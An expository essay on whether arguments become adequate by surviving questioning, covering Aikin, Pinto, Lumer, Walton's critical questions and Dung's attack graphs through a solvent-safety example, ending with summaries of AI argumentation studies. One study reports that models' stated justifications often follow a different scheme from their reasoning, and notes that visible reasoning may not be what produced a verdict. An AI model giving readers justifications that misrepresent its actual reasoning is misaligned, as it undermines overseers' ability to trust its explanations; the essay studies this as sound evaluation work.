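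Aikin replies with a case in which an expert has good evidence for a claim and a listener raises worries that the expert has long known to be harmless. The expert thinks discussing them is a waste of time. But the listener knows enough to see the worries and not enough to see why they fail, so they look to her like serious defeaters, and the expert's silence looks like dogmatism. Aikin says the expert's argument succeeds in an "absolute" sense, which doesn't depend on the audience, but fails in a "relational" sense, because it doesn't give this listener reasons she can recognise as good.

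This is a good explanation of why experts should answer people who are mistaken. But it also gives Adler much of what he wanted, because the argument was good in the absolute sense without any tier. Biro and Siegel could accept the whole case, since they already hold that a good argument may fail to move someone who lacks the knowledge to appreciate it. Aikin has shown that an argument can't justify a conclusion *to* a reader who has an unanswered defeater.

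Aikin's account is also unclear about which objections count. He says that a listener who has an objection, "even if unjustified", isn't rational in accepting the conclusion until she sees why the objection fails. But by his own definition, a false claim that she has no reason to believe isn't a defeater. Suppose a worker has a baseless hunch that Rao invented the data. If the hunch defeats the argument for him, the definition is too narrow. If it doesn't, justification doesn't require the author to answer him. The second option seems better, because otherwise anyone could cancel their reasons for believing something just by doubting it.

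### Whether the regress stops

Aikin answers Govier by treating her regress as a version of an old problem about justification that also appears in the Münchhausen trilemma. He offers three possible responses and does not choose between them. Some reasons, such as experiences, may need no supporting argument. A system of beliefs may support itself by explaining and predicting well. Or there may always be more to say. In that case, people stop only for practical reasons, because they are tired or hungry or the audience is persuaded, and they promise to resume if more questions arise.

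If people stop answering objections only for practical reasons, the regress remains. No finite text could meet the requirement, and the arguers' fatigue is a poor reason for a factory to adopt an exposure limit.

Aikin's derivation contains a better answer to Govier's regress than the three he gives. It requires a reply only where the reader has a defeater. An author who answers an objection by citing an independent laboratory can stop there unless the reader has some reason to doubt that answer, such as having heard that the laboratory reused Rao's samples. Govier's regress needs the premise that *every* argument must have a tier, and nothing in the derivation supports that premise. Aikin does add that arguers should answer objections the audience would probably meet in similar discussions, but only a limited number of these are in circulation at any time. Somebody may raise a new one next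 year, but the reader can still accept the conclusion for now.

A drawback of this solution is that the author owes fewer answers to readers who know less. An author writing for people who have never heard of the liver study could leave it out and still deal with every defeater those readers know of.

### Preserving entitlement

On Aikin's definition, a fact can defeat an argument even for a reader who has never heard of that fact, because a defeater need only be true. Pinto (2013), in *Truth and the virtue of arguments*, holds instead that a consideration defeats a defeasible argument only for people who know it or have some reason to believe it.

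This is one of Pinto's grounds for proposing, first in 2006, that a good inference should preserve entitlement, a term he takes from the philosopher Robert Brandom. If it is reasonable for someone to accept the premises, a good inference makes it reasonable for them to accept the conclusion. Logicians, by contrast, praise valid inferences for preserving truth.

An example from Feldman, which Pinto borrows, shows why true premises aren't enough to make an argument adequate. Someone on a canoe trip in the wilderness knows that a neighbour voted for either A or B, but doesn't know which. One could argue that the neighbour didn't vote for A, so she voted for B, or that she didn't vote for B, so she voted for A. Both arguments are valid, and one has only true premises. But neither gives the canoeist any reason to believe its conclusion, because the canoeist isn't entitled to the premise about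 whom the neighbour didn't vote for.

Pinto also points out that defeasible conclusions cause trouble when people combine them. Suppose ten solvents each have an independent 90% chance of being safe. We can reasonably call each one "probably safe", but the chance that all ten are safe is only about 35%. People therefore have to keep words like "probably" attached to a conclusion, so that others know how far they may rely on it in further reasoning. Pinto concedes that neither of his arguments covers deductively valid inferences, although the canoe example does.

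Pinto's proposal favours the epistemic camp because it allows that a reader can be entitled to a conclusion nobody has ever questioned. He notes that Goldman described good arguments in much the same way, as ones that transmit justification from premises to conclusion. Pinto rejects Huss's consensus theory as a general account, though he allows that an argument can be good for settling a disagreement without being good in other respects. Like the dialogical camp, he thinks that people discover and revise their standards by challenging one another, and that appraising an argument means joining the discussion.

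Pinto's view also supports a duty to answer objections, since a reader who has reason to believe an objection loses her entitlement until she has an answer. But if Rao tested the wrong solvent and the reader has no way of knowing, she remains entitled. Although that fits the idea of accepting a conclusion for now, it could reward people for not looking for objections. Pinto reduces this risk by repeating advice from a textbook he wrote with Blair, which tells people to investigate a premise when there is a particular reason to doubt it, when it concerns unfamiliar matters, or when a great deal depends on the conclusion. An exposure limit meets at least the last condition.

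### What the author of the Rao report would have to answer

As it stands, the Rao argument has a core and no tier. Suppose that its author has read the literature on solvent X and is writing for the factory's managers, safety officer and workers. The duty then applies differently to different objections:

| Objection | Does the author have to answer it in the text? |
|---|---|
| A published study found liver damage at 5 parts per million | Yes, because it would show the conclusion to be false |
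| Rao has withdrawn the study | Yes, and the author will probably have to find other evidence or drop the conclusion |
| A public register shows that the maker pays Rao | Yes, because it removes much of the support that Rao's word provides |
| Dr Lee, an equally qualified toxicologist, says the level is unsafe | Yes, because it is a serious alternative position |
| Workers can smell the solvent at that level, so it must be harming them | Yes for Govier, if the workers take it seriously; for Johnson, only after the stronger objections |
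| Experts are sometimes wrong | Only if readers take it seriously, since it applies equally to every expert |
| Rao tested a different solvent with a similar name | Only if the author could be expected to know |

Whether an author is at fault for missing the last objection can depend on what the author ought to have read. If the name of the chemical is on the first page of Rao's study, an author who cites the study should have noticed the mistake. If the supplier mislabelled the drum, the author has done nothing wrong, but the argument still gives no reason to think that solvent X is safe.

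With a dialectical tier, the passage might say that the maker funded Rao's study but that an independent review using other data reached the same limit, and that the workers with liver damage had also handled a second solvent known to cause it. It might also say that Dr Lee recommends a lower limit because some workers have existing liver disease, and that the author therefore restricts the conclusion to healthy adults. Govier would count that restriction as a proper response, since arguers may amend a position instead of defending it.

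The officer can check more in this passage than in the original sentence. She can apply two of Johnson's three criteria by reading the liver study to see whether the author described it accurately, and by checking whether exposure to the second solvent explains the damage. The third criterion, whether the author chose the appropriate objections, is much harder to apply because she would need to know about the ones the author left out. If the author had omitted the liver study and answered only the complaint about the smell, she would have had to search the literature herself to find the gap.

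## Does questioning make an argument adequate or reveal that it is?

An author can answer every objection anyone has raised and still be wrong about solvent X, because nobody may have thought of the objection that matters. An author can also have excellent evidence and explain it badly. So whether an argument survives questioning is one matter, and whether it has a defeater that nothing else defeats is another. Together they give four cases:

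| | No undefeated defeater exists | An undefeated defeater exists |
|---|---|---|
| The argument survives questioning | Rao's study is sound, and the author produces it | Rao tested a different solvent with a similar name, and nobody notices |
| The argument fails questioning | Rao's study is sound, but the author can't say what Rao's opinion rests on | Rao has withdrawn the study, and the author admits it when asked |

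Dialogical and epistemic theorists agree that the argument is adequate when the author produces a sound study, and inadequate when the author has to admit that Rao withdrew it. They could disagree about the mix-up over names and the author who answers badly.

In the mix-up, the safety officer gets good answers to all six of Walton's questions, although Rao's word gives the conclusion no real support. But if the supplier mislabelled the drum and left no trace of the mistake, both accounts may still let her accept the conclusion for now, since none of her evidence counts against it.

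The accounts give different results when the officer already has the evidence that defeats the argument. Suppose Rao's study is in her file, and its first page names the chemical Rao tested. She has read the page but never compared the two names, and none of the six questions prompted her to. The argument has survived her questioning, although her own evidence defeats it. When she notices, she will think she overlooked something. It would be odd for her to insist that the argument was adequate until then.

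Godden and Walton could reply that an argument is acceptable only if its proponent can answer the critical questions, whether or not anyone asks them. This condition correctly implies that the argument was never acceptable, but only because its author had no good answer to a question that nobody asked, "Which chemical did Rao test?"

Suppose instead that the author answers badly. The officer asks what Rao's opinion rests on, and the author, who has forgotten about the two-year rat study, says something vague about long experience. Both accounts agree that the officer shouldn't accept the conclusion yet, because she has seen no evidence. But a colleague who read the rat study last year is also listening. She has as much reason to trust Rao's verdict as she had before the author spoke, so the argument is still adequate for her, even though the author has just failed to defend it. A defender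 of the dialogical account can say that the colleague would have given a better answer, but this again judges the argument by an exchange that could have taken place instead of the one that did.

### Three kinds of success

Lumer (2022), in *An Epistemological Appraisal of Walton's Argument Schemes*, gives a general defence of the epistemic side. Walton, Reed and Macagno say that an argument defaults if its proponent can't adequately answer a critical question. Lumer objects that they don't say what kind of success the argument then lacks. It could be validity in his broad sense, which guarantees that the conclusion is at least probably true, suitability for a particular reader, which he calls "adequacy", or success in actually persuading that reader by rational means. He argues that all three are independent of dialogue.

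Whether an argument meets the conditions for validity, such as having true premises, doesn't depend on what people say about it afterwards. If the officer finds a mistake in the author's reasoning, the mistake was there before she found it.

Suitability varies from reader to reader, but Lumer thinks it doesn't depend on dialogue, since an argument in a book can suit somebody born long after the writer died. He accepts that a conversation often helps, either because the reader learns something or because the arguer switches to a better argument, but he denies that it makes an argument suitable in a "quasi-magical" way. When the author shows the officer the rat study, the officer gains the same reason to trust Rao that she would have gained by finding the study in a library.

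On persuasion, Lumer considers people who remain unconvinced by a valid and suitable argument. Some need time to absorb it, and others are reluctant because they would have to revise too many of their beliefs. He points out that critical questions create neither obstacle. But they may well help to remove one, so this is the weakest of his three claims. It is also the least important, since neither camp thinks an argument is adequate just because it persuades.

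A dialogical theorist can object that Lumer has defined validity in a way that rules out any role for dialogue. Lumer expects readers to resist his epistemological assumptions, so he adds arguments that rely on them less. In one of these, a simple-minded listener accepts nearly all of a bad argument, while a clever listener accepts almost none of it. If adequacy depended on how the listener responds, the same argument would be good for one and bad for the other. Walton's defenders could reply that the critic must be competent, but a competent critic is one who is good at noticing real faults, and those faults must exist before anyone can notice them.

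Lumer also thinks that Walton directs many of the questions to the wrong person. The officer gains little by asking the author whether Rao is an expert on solvents, because the author has just said so. She has to check for herself, and if she finds that Rao is a botanist, she should say so instead of asking. Asking the author for a justification makes sense only when she can't tell. A poor answer shows that the argument doesn't suit her, but doesn't settle whether it is valid.

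This explains why the officer and her colleague may reasonably respond differently to the same bad answer. But it understates how useful it is to ask an author whether a premise is true. An author who is asked "Did Rao really say 'safe'?" may go back to the notes and find that Rao said something weaker. Asking is often the easiest way to check, even when the answer is already in the notes.

### What the critical questions look for

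If questioning makes arguments adequate, much depends on the critical questions in Walton, Reed and Macagno's 2008 book. Lumer sorted the questions for all 104 of the book's schemes (counting variants separately) by content.

| What the question asks | Number | An example from the collection, in plainer words |
|---|---|---|
| Does some fact break the link between premises and conclusion in this case? | 64 | What other consequences of the action should one consider? |
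| Is a premise true? | 52 | Is it possible to do what the plan requires? |
| How is a premise justified? | 29 | What evidence, such as a poll, shows that people generally accept the claim? |
| Does the conclusion follow? | 8 | Does the example support the generalisation? |
| Is there a reason to think the conclusion false? | 3 | Is the witness's statement consistent with itself? |
| Which premise is missing? | 1 | Why is the alleged inconsistency a reason to reject the argument? |

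He couldn't classify another seven, and he regards four entries, "rebuttal factors" listed in place of questions, as undercutters. The total is 168. The undercutter questions and the two large groups about premises account for 145 (about 86%). Most of what a critic asks therefore concerns whether something is true or what evidence supports it, and the answer doesn't depend on her asking.

Lumer found no critical questions for 49 of the 104 schemes in the collection. He counts 28 schemes as deductively valid, or valid once one adds a premise that is true by definition, and these may not need any. But even if all 28 are among the 49, at least 21 defeasible schemes have no questions. If an argument became adequate by surviving the questions attached to its scheme, an argument that fitted one of these schemes could never fail. Walton's defenders can appeal to relevant questions outside the list,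 but then relevance, not the list, determines which questions an argument must survive.

Lumer concludes that critical questions are aids to searching. They direct a reader to the places where arguments of a given type tend to be weak, but they prove nothing, and a particular argument may have no weakness there. Becker comes to a similar view, although he wants to reconstruct every argument as deductive and Lumer does not. He thinks a memorised list of questions is valuable in the middle of a debate, when there is no time to write out the unstated premises. But he holds that someone who wants to know whether an argument is sound should write them out, because otherwise they have to rely on common sense to fill the gaps.

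Lumer tests whether the questions do anything more by using the scheme in which somebody in a position to know about a subject says that a claim is true, so the claim is true. Its three critical questions are whether the source is in a position to know, whether the source is honest, and whether the source really said it. The first and last ask whether the stated premises are true. The question about honesty can become a third premise, "the source is honest", which leaves a critic nothing on the list to ask. The conclusion still doesn't follow with certainty, because an honest person in a position to know may not have looked into the matter, may have forgotten the answer, or may have a special reason to lie on this occasion.

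The answers to the questions can't explain why the three premises support the conclusion, because the premises already include those answers. Lumer explains the support with a statistical premise, for instance that honest people are right about 95% of the time when they speak about things within their competence. The conclusion is then about 95% probable, provided that the reader has no better information. The figure is only an illustration, but some premise of this kind must be true for the source's word to be evidence for the conclusion.

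Walton rejected readings of this kind because two well-placed sources can contradict each other. If each source made its own claim 95% probable, a claim and its denial would both be 95% probable, which is impossible. Lumer answers that a reader who has heard both sources has better information than either statement provides alone, so neither original calculation applies and she must calculate again using both statements. He adds that Walton's own version has a worse problem, since under the bare scheme she would have to accept both the claim and its denial.

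Walton could still say that critics may go beyond the list and ask whether the source has looked into the matter. They should, but each good answer again becomes a premise, and its value depends on whether people who have looked into such matters are usually right.

### Was the fault there from the beginning?

According to Lumer, when a critic shows that an argument is unsuitable, its unsuitability "existed from the beginning" and people had merely failed to recognise it. This doesn't seem to fit one of the cases he has in mind, in which the critic contributes new information that undercuts the argument. A few pages later, Lumer says that such an argument is "now no longer adequate", which implies that it was suitable before.

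Lumer says in *Argument Schemes* (2011) that an argument for a probability has to match the reader's own evidence. Whether such an argument is suitable therefore depends on who is reading it and when.

Suppose the officer already knew that the maker of solvent X pays Rao, but the author didn't. The argument never suited the officer, but it suited the author until the officer mentioned the payment. Both of Lumer's descriptions are then correct, though they apply to different people.

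Suppose instead that neither the officer nor the author knows who pays Rao. The officer asks, and the author finds the answer in a public register. Before the search, neither evidence base included the payment, so the argument was adequate for both of them. Biro and Siegel would say that it was defective all along, because anyone could have consulted the register.

A question can also lead to new evidence. Suppose the officer's doubts lead the company to commission a study, which finds liver damage at 5 parts per million. The solvent was dangerous from the start, but this evidence didn't exist until the study was done. Even by Biro and Siegel's standard, the argument could have been good before the study and bad after it.

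So Lumer's claim holds for false premises, bad inferences and information that one of the parties already had, but it is wrong about evidence that the questioning produces, at least for suitability. He can protect validity by tying it to a stated evidence base, since it will always be true that the level was probably safe given the studies available in spring. But that does not settle what the officer may believe in autumn, which is what she wants to know.

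The exception doesn't help the dialogical account much. The argument loses its support because of the liver study, and it would have lost the same support if the company had commissioned the study to satisfy an insurer. Questioning can cause an argument to become inadequate, just as it can lead an author to better evidence. But the dialogical account also claims that adequacy consists in surviving the questions, and the liver study doesn't require that to be true.

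### When there is nobody to question

People assess many arguments without being able to question anyone. A reader can judge one of Plato's arguments, and a person can examine their own reasoning before sharing it. Lumer takes this as another sign that adequacy doesn't depend on dialogue, because nobody here answers questions or bears a burden of proof.

The philosopher Ian Dove replied in 2011 that we can imagine an ideal or abstract partner in place of the missing one, as Lumer reports in a footnote. We can work out whether a defender of Platonism would be able to answer us, even though Plato can't. Somebody who examines their own argument can play both parts.

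Lumer answers that people can imagine such conversations but usually don't, and don't need to. He offers no evidence for this psychological claim, and it hardly matters, since Dove could be right about what makes an assessment correct even if nobody ever imagined a conversation. Lumer's other answer, which is better, uses an example. Suppose a reader objects that one of Plato's proposals would have harmful side effects of a kind nobody knew about in Plato's time. The imagined Plato has no reply. But whether the objection is correct depends on whether the side effects exist and are as harmful as the reader thinks, not on Plato's silence, and she may be in a better position than Plato was to find out.

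Dove might point out that he spoke of a defender of Platonism, who could be alive today and know about the side effects. If the side effects are real and serious, this defender would have no good reply, so the imagined conversation would have the right outcome. But it would do so because we gave the defender the relevant knowledge, which raises the question of how much the imagined parties should know.

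If the officer imagines a critic who knows only what she knows and thinks only of what she thinks of, the critic won't ask which chemical Rao tested. The argument will withstand the critic's questions, just as it withstood her own, and she can still miss a defeater in her own file.

If the dialogical theorist imagines a critic who misses nothing, the argument fails, as it should. But she can't work out what this critic would say without first knowing which defeaters there are. Surviving such a critic amounts to having no undefeated defeater, which an epistemic theorist could have said without mentioning a critic. The same is true of a critic who knows only what is in the officer's file but reasons about it perfectly, since surviving that critic amounts to having no undefeated defeater in the file.

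The dialogical theorist might choose a critic between these two, such as an experienced toxicologist who prepares carefully and occasionally makes mistakes. This critic's verdicts would differ from the epistemic ones only where the toxicologist overlooks a real defeater or accepts a spurious one, and it is hard to see why those mistakes should make an argument any better or worse. A competent critic is a sensible standard for deciding whether the officer has been careful enough to escape blame, but an officer who meets it can still have accepted a bad argument.

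### Attack graphs and the game played on them

Computer scientists have an exact version of the claim that an argument survives an ideal critic exactly when it has no undefeated defeater. It builds on Phan Minh Dung's theory in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995), which represents a dispute as a set of arguments and a list of which arguments attack which. This can be drawn as a graph, with a point for each argument and an arrow for each attack. The theory does not represent what is inside the arguments.

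Dung calls an argument acceptable with respect to a set S of arguments if S contains a counterattack on every argument that attacks it. F(S) is the set of all arguments acceptable with respect to S, and the grounded extension is the smallest set G for which F(G) = G. In a finite graph, one can find it by starting with the empty set and applying F repeatedly until nothing changes. The first step collects the arguments that nothing attacks, the next adds the arguments they defend, and so on. *Notes on Abstract Argumentation Theory* (2018) states that every graph has exactly one grounded extension, which may be empty.

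Consider three arguments about solvent X:

- a: Rao, a toxicologist, says the level is safe, so it is safe.
- b: A newspaper reports that the maker pays Rao, so Rao's word is not a reason to think the level safe.
- c: The newspaper confused Rao with somebody else of the same name, so its report is no reason to distrust Rao.

Here b attacks a, and c attacks b. Nothing attacks c, so the calculation goes:

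- F(∅) = {c}
- F({c}) = {a, c}
- F({a, c}) = {a, c}

The grounded extension is {a, c}, and the Rao argument is in. This is reinstatement, as in Pollock's story about the swans. Now add a fourth argument that no critic has raised:

- d: Rao tested a different solvent with a similar name, so Rao's word tells us nothing about solvent X.

Since d attacks a and nothing attacks d, the calculation changes:

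- F(∅) = {c, d}
- F({c, d}) = {c, d}

Now a is no longer in the extension. The author's answer to the newspaper is as good as it was, and c is still in the extension, but c does not address the mix-up.

Researchers have also described such graphs through a game between a proponent and a critic. The proponent begins with a, and the two then take turns, starting with the critic, each attacking the argument the other has just played. Whoever can't move loses. The proponent may not use the same argument twice in one line of play, but the critic may. A winning strategy for the proponent is a plan that wins whatever the critic does. Frtús (2014), in *Credulous and Skeptical Argument Games for Complete Semantics*, expresses this requirement for a related family of games by having the critic play every possible counterargument. Each counterargument starts a new branch, and the proponent must win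 every branch.

In a finite graph, an argument belongs to the grounded extension exactly when the proponent has a winning strategy for it. *Formal Verification of Debates in Argumentation Theory* (2019) uses this equivalence to let software decide whether an argument is acceptable by checking for a winning strategy.

It holds because of the order in which arguments enter the extension. In the graph without d, c enters at step one and a at step two. *Tenability and Weak Semantics* (2026) points out that every member of the extension is defended by arguments that entered before it. So whenever the critic attacks a member, the proponent can answer with an argument from an earlier step. The step number falls with each answer, so by step one at the latest the proponent has played an argument that nothing attacks.

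For the other direction, suppose the proponent has a winning strategy. Each line of play ends with an unattacked argument by the proponent, which is in the grounded extension. Arguments in the extension defend the proponent's previous argument against every attack, so that argument is in the extension too. Repeating this step back to the start of play shows that a is in the extension.

The ban on repetition matters when two arguments attack each other. For example, Dr Lee, who is as well qualified as Rao, says that the level is unsafe. The critic plays Lee's argument, and the proponent loses because the only reply would be to repeat Rao's. Neither expert's argument is in the grounded extension, which agrees with Pollock's advice to believe neither. Frtús states the underlying principle as a lemma: an argument can't be in the grounded extension if its only defender is itself.

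The game also shows what goes wrong in the two contested cases. With d in the graph, the author has no winning strategy, because a critic could play d straight away. But an officer who hasn't thought of d plays b, hears c and gives up, so the author wins that round anyway. The author who forgot the rat study had a winning strategy but lost. Surviving actual questions means winning the rounds that people happen to play. The theorem doesn't cover those rounds, because it concerns a critic who would find every attack in the graph.

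### What the equivalence leaves open

Both the dialogical and the epistemic accounts can claim the theorem as support. Dung starts from the saying that whoever has the last word laughs best, and explains believing a statement in terms of defending it successfully against counterarguments, which sounds dialogical. But his definition of the grounded extension mentions no players or moves. Frtús compares argument games to proof systems in mathematical logic, which give a step-by-step way to reach results that are also defined independently. This suggests that the game is a method for finding out which arguments stand. The theorem shows only that the two tests always agree, which would be true whichever of them explained the other.

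It also doesn't determine how strict the standard should be. The grounded extension is only one way to decide which arguments to accept together, and *Corruption and Audit in Strategic Argumentation* (2020) describes it as highly sceptical. Under a more permissive standard, an argument passes if it belongs to some set of arguments that has no internal conflict and defends itself against all attacks. Rao's argument and Lee's would each pass by answering the other, though nobody could accept both at once. Permissive standards have matching games too, so the existence of a matching game doesn't help the officer choose between standards.

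Somebody also has to decide what counts as an attack. In Dung's opening example, two people whose countries are at war argue about whose government is blocking negotiations. One gets the last word by calling the other's government terrorist. He offers no evidence, but in the theory this counts as an attack like any other. A worker's baseless hunch that Rao invented the data would likewise remove argument a from the extension if someone added it to the graph and nobody could refute it.

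Attacks in these graphs are also all or nothing. In the invented figures used earlier, the payment to Rao lowered the probability of safety from 0.82 to 0.61, which defeats the argument if the factory requires at least 0.8 but not if it requires 0.6. Whoever draws the arrow from b to a has already judged that the drop is large enough to defeat the argument.

Above all, the theorem doesn't say where the graph comes from. Dung assumes an "arbitrary but fixed" graph and proves results about it, without asking who put the arguments there. Suppose the mix-up is real, somebody could discover it from the first page of Rao's study, and nobody has raised it. Whether a is in the grounded extension then depends on how one fills the graph:

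| Arguments in the graph | Is the Rao argument in the grounded extension? |
|---|---|
| Those that somebody has raised | Yes, because d is missing |
| Those that the officer's own evidence supports | No if the study is in her file; yes if it isn't and nothing else she knows points to the mix-up |
| Those that evidence people could find supports | No, because anyone could read the first page |
| Those that the whole truth supports | No, and the same goes for every argument with a false conclusion |

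Carneades uses the arguments that people have put forward. Lumer and Pinto are closest to using the officer's own evidence, and Biro and Siegel are closest to using whatever evidence people could find. No one in this debate requires the whole truth, since even Biro and Siegel accept that an excellent argument may have a false conclusion.

All four graphs have a grounded extension and a matching game, so a dialogical theorist can describe the epistemic verdicts in terms of winning strategies. But she can't derive those verdicts from a graph that contains only what people have said. The case of the officer's file counts against that graph, because the officer could have found d and had no excuse for leaving it out.

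Once the officer has settled which arguments belong in the graph, she can work out the result alone. Other people are useful before that, because one of them may think of d.

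## Putting critical questions to an AI system's reasoning

When nobody else is available to raise objections, the safety officer can simulate a critic by playing the part herself, working through a checklist or giving the part to an AI model. Walton's schemes suit this because most of the common ones come with critical questions. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, used them to test how well nine AI models can defend their answers to moral dilemmas. One model asked the questions and two marked the replies.

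### Four phases

The researchers took 200 dilemmas from the MoralChoice collection, all with no clearly better option. MoralChoice supplies two possible actions for each dilemma, but the researchers left these out so that the models could answer in their own words. In an invented dilemma that illustrates the test, a traveller tells a pharmacist that he has run out of insulin, but he has no prescription, and the law requires one.

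1. Verdict: the model decides what the pharmacist should do. The researchers separate the reasoning it produced before the verdict from the justification it then gives the reader, and put both through the remaining phases.
2. Scheme and questions: Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, decides which of Walton's schemes each text follows. It chooses from thirteen schemes common in moral argument, with about forty-five others in reserve. It then rewords the scheme's critical questions to fit the dilemma. "What other consequences should one consider?" might become "Could handing over the insulin harm the traveller?"
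3. Defence: the model under test answers the questions.
4. Scoring: Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 separately mark the defence by Govier's criteria, which are acceptable premises, relevance and good grounds. They mark each answer and then the defence as a whole, and each mark is "not met", "partially met" or "fully met".

A defence fails if it gets the lowest mark on any of these criteria. The judges also recorded whether the model kept to its position, but this didn't count towards failure.

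Two judges were each to mark two texts from each of nine models on each of 200 dilemmas, giving a possible 7,200 sets of marks, or cells. OpenAI encrypts GPT-5.4's reasoning, so the judges could not mark it, which removed 400 cells. Refusals and formatting errors removed another 22, leaving 6,778.

The procedure is dialogical, but the judges decide whether an answer is good enough by asking whether its claims are reasonable and give enough support. An epistemic theorist could use the same criteria. The procedure also has only one round of questions, so nobody follows up a weak answer as the safety officer did when she asked to see Rao's study.

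### Who failed, and how

The models' average marks ranged from 0.71 to 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means "partially met". Their failure rates varied much more.

| Model | Cells in which the defence failed | Dilemmas on which the justification followed a different scheme from the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.0% | Unknown, because the reasoning is encrypted |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 3.3% | 21.0% |
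| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.3% | 21.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 7.5% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3% | 20.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 11.3% | 23.0% |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 12.8% | 33.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 50.6% | 42.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.8% | 37.5% |

Claude and Llama account for about two thirds of all the failures. Llama's figure is partly due to formatting, since it often did not follow the instruction to mark where its answer began, and the software treated its whole reply as reasoning. Claude's failures were nearly all about sufficiency. In 51.1% of its cells, the judge found that the defence as a whole did not adequately address the questions. Hardly any model gave irrelevant answers.

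Defences with weak grounds contained more hedging, with about 13 words such as "may", "could" and "perhaps" per thousand, compared with about 9 in the others. They were also more likely to include expressions of doubt such as "I think" or "unclear". The weakest and strongest defences were similar in length, with medians of 738 and 767 words. The judges recorded a model contradicting or abandoning its original argument in only 144 cells, about 2%. Models much more often kept their verdict but weakened it.

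The two judges both marked 3,389 defences and agreed on whether the defence had failed in 89.6% of cases. A human reviewer settled the other 352. This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because only 18% of the defences failed, and two judges who each failed 18% at random would still agree about 70% of the time. The judges agreed least on defences by Claude and Llama, where failures were common and they agreed in only about 70% of cases. That is enough agreement to show a large difference between GPT-5.4 and Claude, but not to rely on the verdict for any single defence by Claude without the human review.

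Each of the eight models whose reasoning the judges could read gave justifications that followed a different scheme from its reasoning on at least a fifth of the dilemmas. Most of the reasoning and most of the justifications argued from a value to an action that would serve it, but argument from consequences was the scheme in about 8% of the reasoning and 16% of the justifications. In the pharmacist's case, a model might reason that people in need deserve help and then tell the reader that refusing could put the traveller in hospital. Henselmans and colleagues call this "rhetorical recoding" and think that models switch to whatever is easiest to defend in a short text. Some of the switches may only be inconsistent labelling, though, because Claude alone assigned the schemes and an argument about helping people in need is also an argument about what happens if nobody does.

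The models also defended their reasoning slightly better than their justifications. The researchers had half expected the opposite, since a model writes the justification for a reader. The gap is small, at most about 0.04 on the scale from 0 to 1, and they acknowledge that their design may have caused it. Models could see both texts when defending their reasoning, but only the justification when defending their justification. People outside the company that runs a model often get only the justification, and even when they can read the reasoning, it may not be what produced the verdict.

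### What a pass is worth

A pass shows that a model can answer the standard objections to its argument, but not that its verdict is right. Henselmans and colleagues intended this. Most tests of AI systems require an answer key, and studies of debate between models have also needed one to tell whether the better side won. The pharmacist's dilemma has no answer key, but people who disagree about ethics might still agree that anyone who makes such a decision should be able to give reasons and answer objections. A model that puts the law first and one that puts the traveller's health first can therefore both pass.

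That tolerance is reasonable for moral dilemmas but awkward for solvent X. If one model defends "5 parts per million is safe", another defends "5 parts per million is unsafe", and both pass, the officer has a cogent argument on each side and no way to choose, which is the situation that worried Govier. The dilemmas also make it unusually easy to judge whether a premise is acceptable, because the case description contains everything there is to know about the traveller and a judge can check a model's claims against it. No such description exists for Rao, so a judge who reads only the report can't tell whether his or her study is real.

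Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the questions for all nine models, marked half of the cells and was one of the models under test. The researchers recognise the problem and reply that GPT-5.4 failed Claude's defences on overall sufficiency at essentially the same rate as Claude did. This is good evidence that Claude marked itself no more leniently or harshly than an outside judge would, although the two judges often failed different defences. The comparison doesn't test the questions, because no other model wrote any. The researchers suggest using at least four judges from unrelated families of models, but the questions would still have a single author unless several models wrote those too.

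A more serious problem is that a model can lose marks for responding properly to a critical question. Suppose a model's verdict is that the pharmacist should hand over the insulin and, when asked about possible harm, the model adds that this holds only if the traveller can show he is diabetic. The new verdict is better, but because it is narrower and more hedged, the judges may decide that the original argument didn't hold up. Yet Govier, whose criteria they are using, would accept the amendment as a proper response.

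Henselmans and colleagues accept that their scoring can't distinguish a justified concession from an evasive one. They searched the defences for phrases such as "on reflection" and "you're right", but 96.7% contained none, so the search was inconclusive. They reply that a concession counts as a failure only when a justification is addressed to nobody. If the traveller were present, he could accept the condition or object to it, and a concession might help the two sides agree. They therefore want future tests to give the model a role and include someone its decision affects. That person would notice some evasions that a judge misses. But two parties can agree on bad grounds, as the managers did about smell, so the traveller's acceptance wouldn't show that the concession was justified.

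Some researchers have worried that a model might imitate moral reasoning without doing any, and that the imitation would fail under questioning. Because the models' defences mostly succeeded, Henselmans and colleagues consider the strong form of this hypothesis refuted for these dilemmas. This inference is doubtful because Walton's questions are standard, and a model that can imitate a moral argument may also be able to imitate replies to the usual objections. Henselmans and colleagues themselves note that the same models failed tests of coherence when they had to act on moral verdicts.

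They make a stronger case when they propose the test as a minimum requirement. A defence that contradicts itself or rests on a premise the judge can see is false is inadequate on any account. An AI-written report that fails in this way needs no further checking, though one that passes still does.

### Can a model think of the right question?

Because the questions came from Walton's lists, the study doesn't show whether a model can find a question that isn't on a list, such as which chemical Rao tested. Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2024) studied this ability separately in *Critical Questions Generation*, which proposed having models read an argument and write the critical questions it raises. They wanted to avoid the outdated or invented facts that can appear in counterarguments written by models, and a question can expose a gap in an argument without asserting anything about how to fill it.

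In 2025, the same researchers and several colleagues ran a competition, which Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues (2025) describe in *Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task*. The data came from 220 passages of real argument, including American presidential debates, the BBC programme *Moral Maze* and online discussions of airline policy. Each passage had about 22 reference questions, some built from Walton's templates and some written by a model. Journalists who specialise in misinformation had labelled each question:

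- useful, if its answer could challenge an argument in the passage;
- unhelpful, if it was a proper question but unlikely to challenge anything;
- invalid, if for example it was unrelated to the passage, could apply to any text, or introduced ideas that the passage didn't contain.

The labels involve judgement. When two annotators labelled the same questions, their agreement was 0.54, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

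Thirteen teams entered systems that wrote three questions for each of 34 passages they hadn't seen. Software compared each question with the reference questions and gave it the label of the closest one. If none was close enough, the organisers labelled the question by hand. A team's score was the percentage of its questions labelled useful.

*ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (Favero, Frases and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning system. One model wrote eight questions about each passage, four with Walton's schemes in its instructions and four without, and another model picked the best three. The team had concentrated on small models that a student could run on a laptop, but the winning entry used OpenAI's GPT-4o for both jobs. Of its 102 questions, 69 were useful, giving it a score of 67.6. The better of the organisers' two simple baselines scored 52.9.

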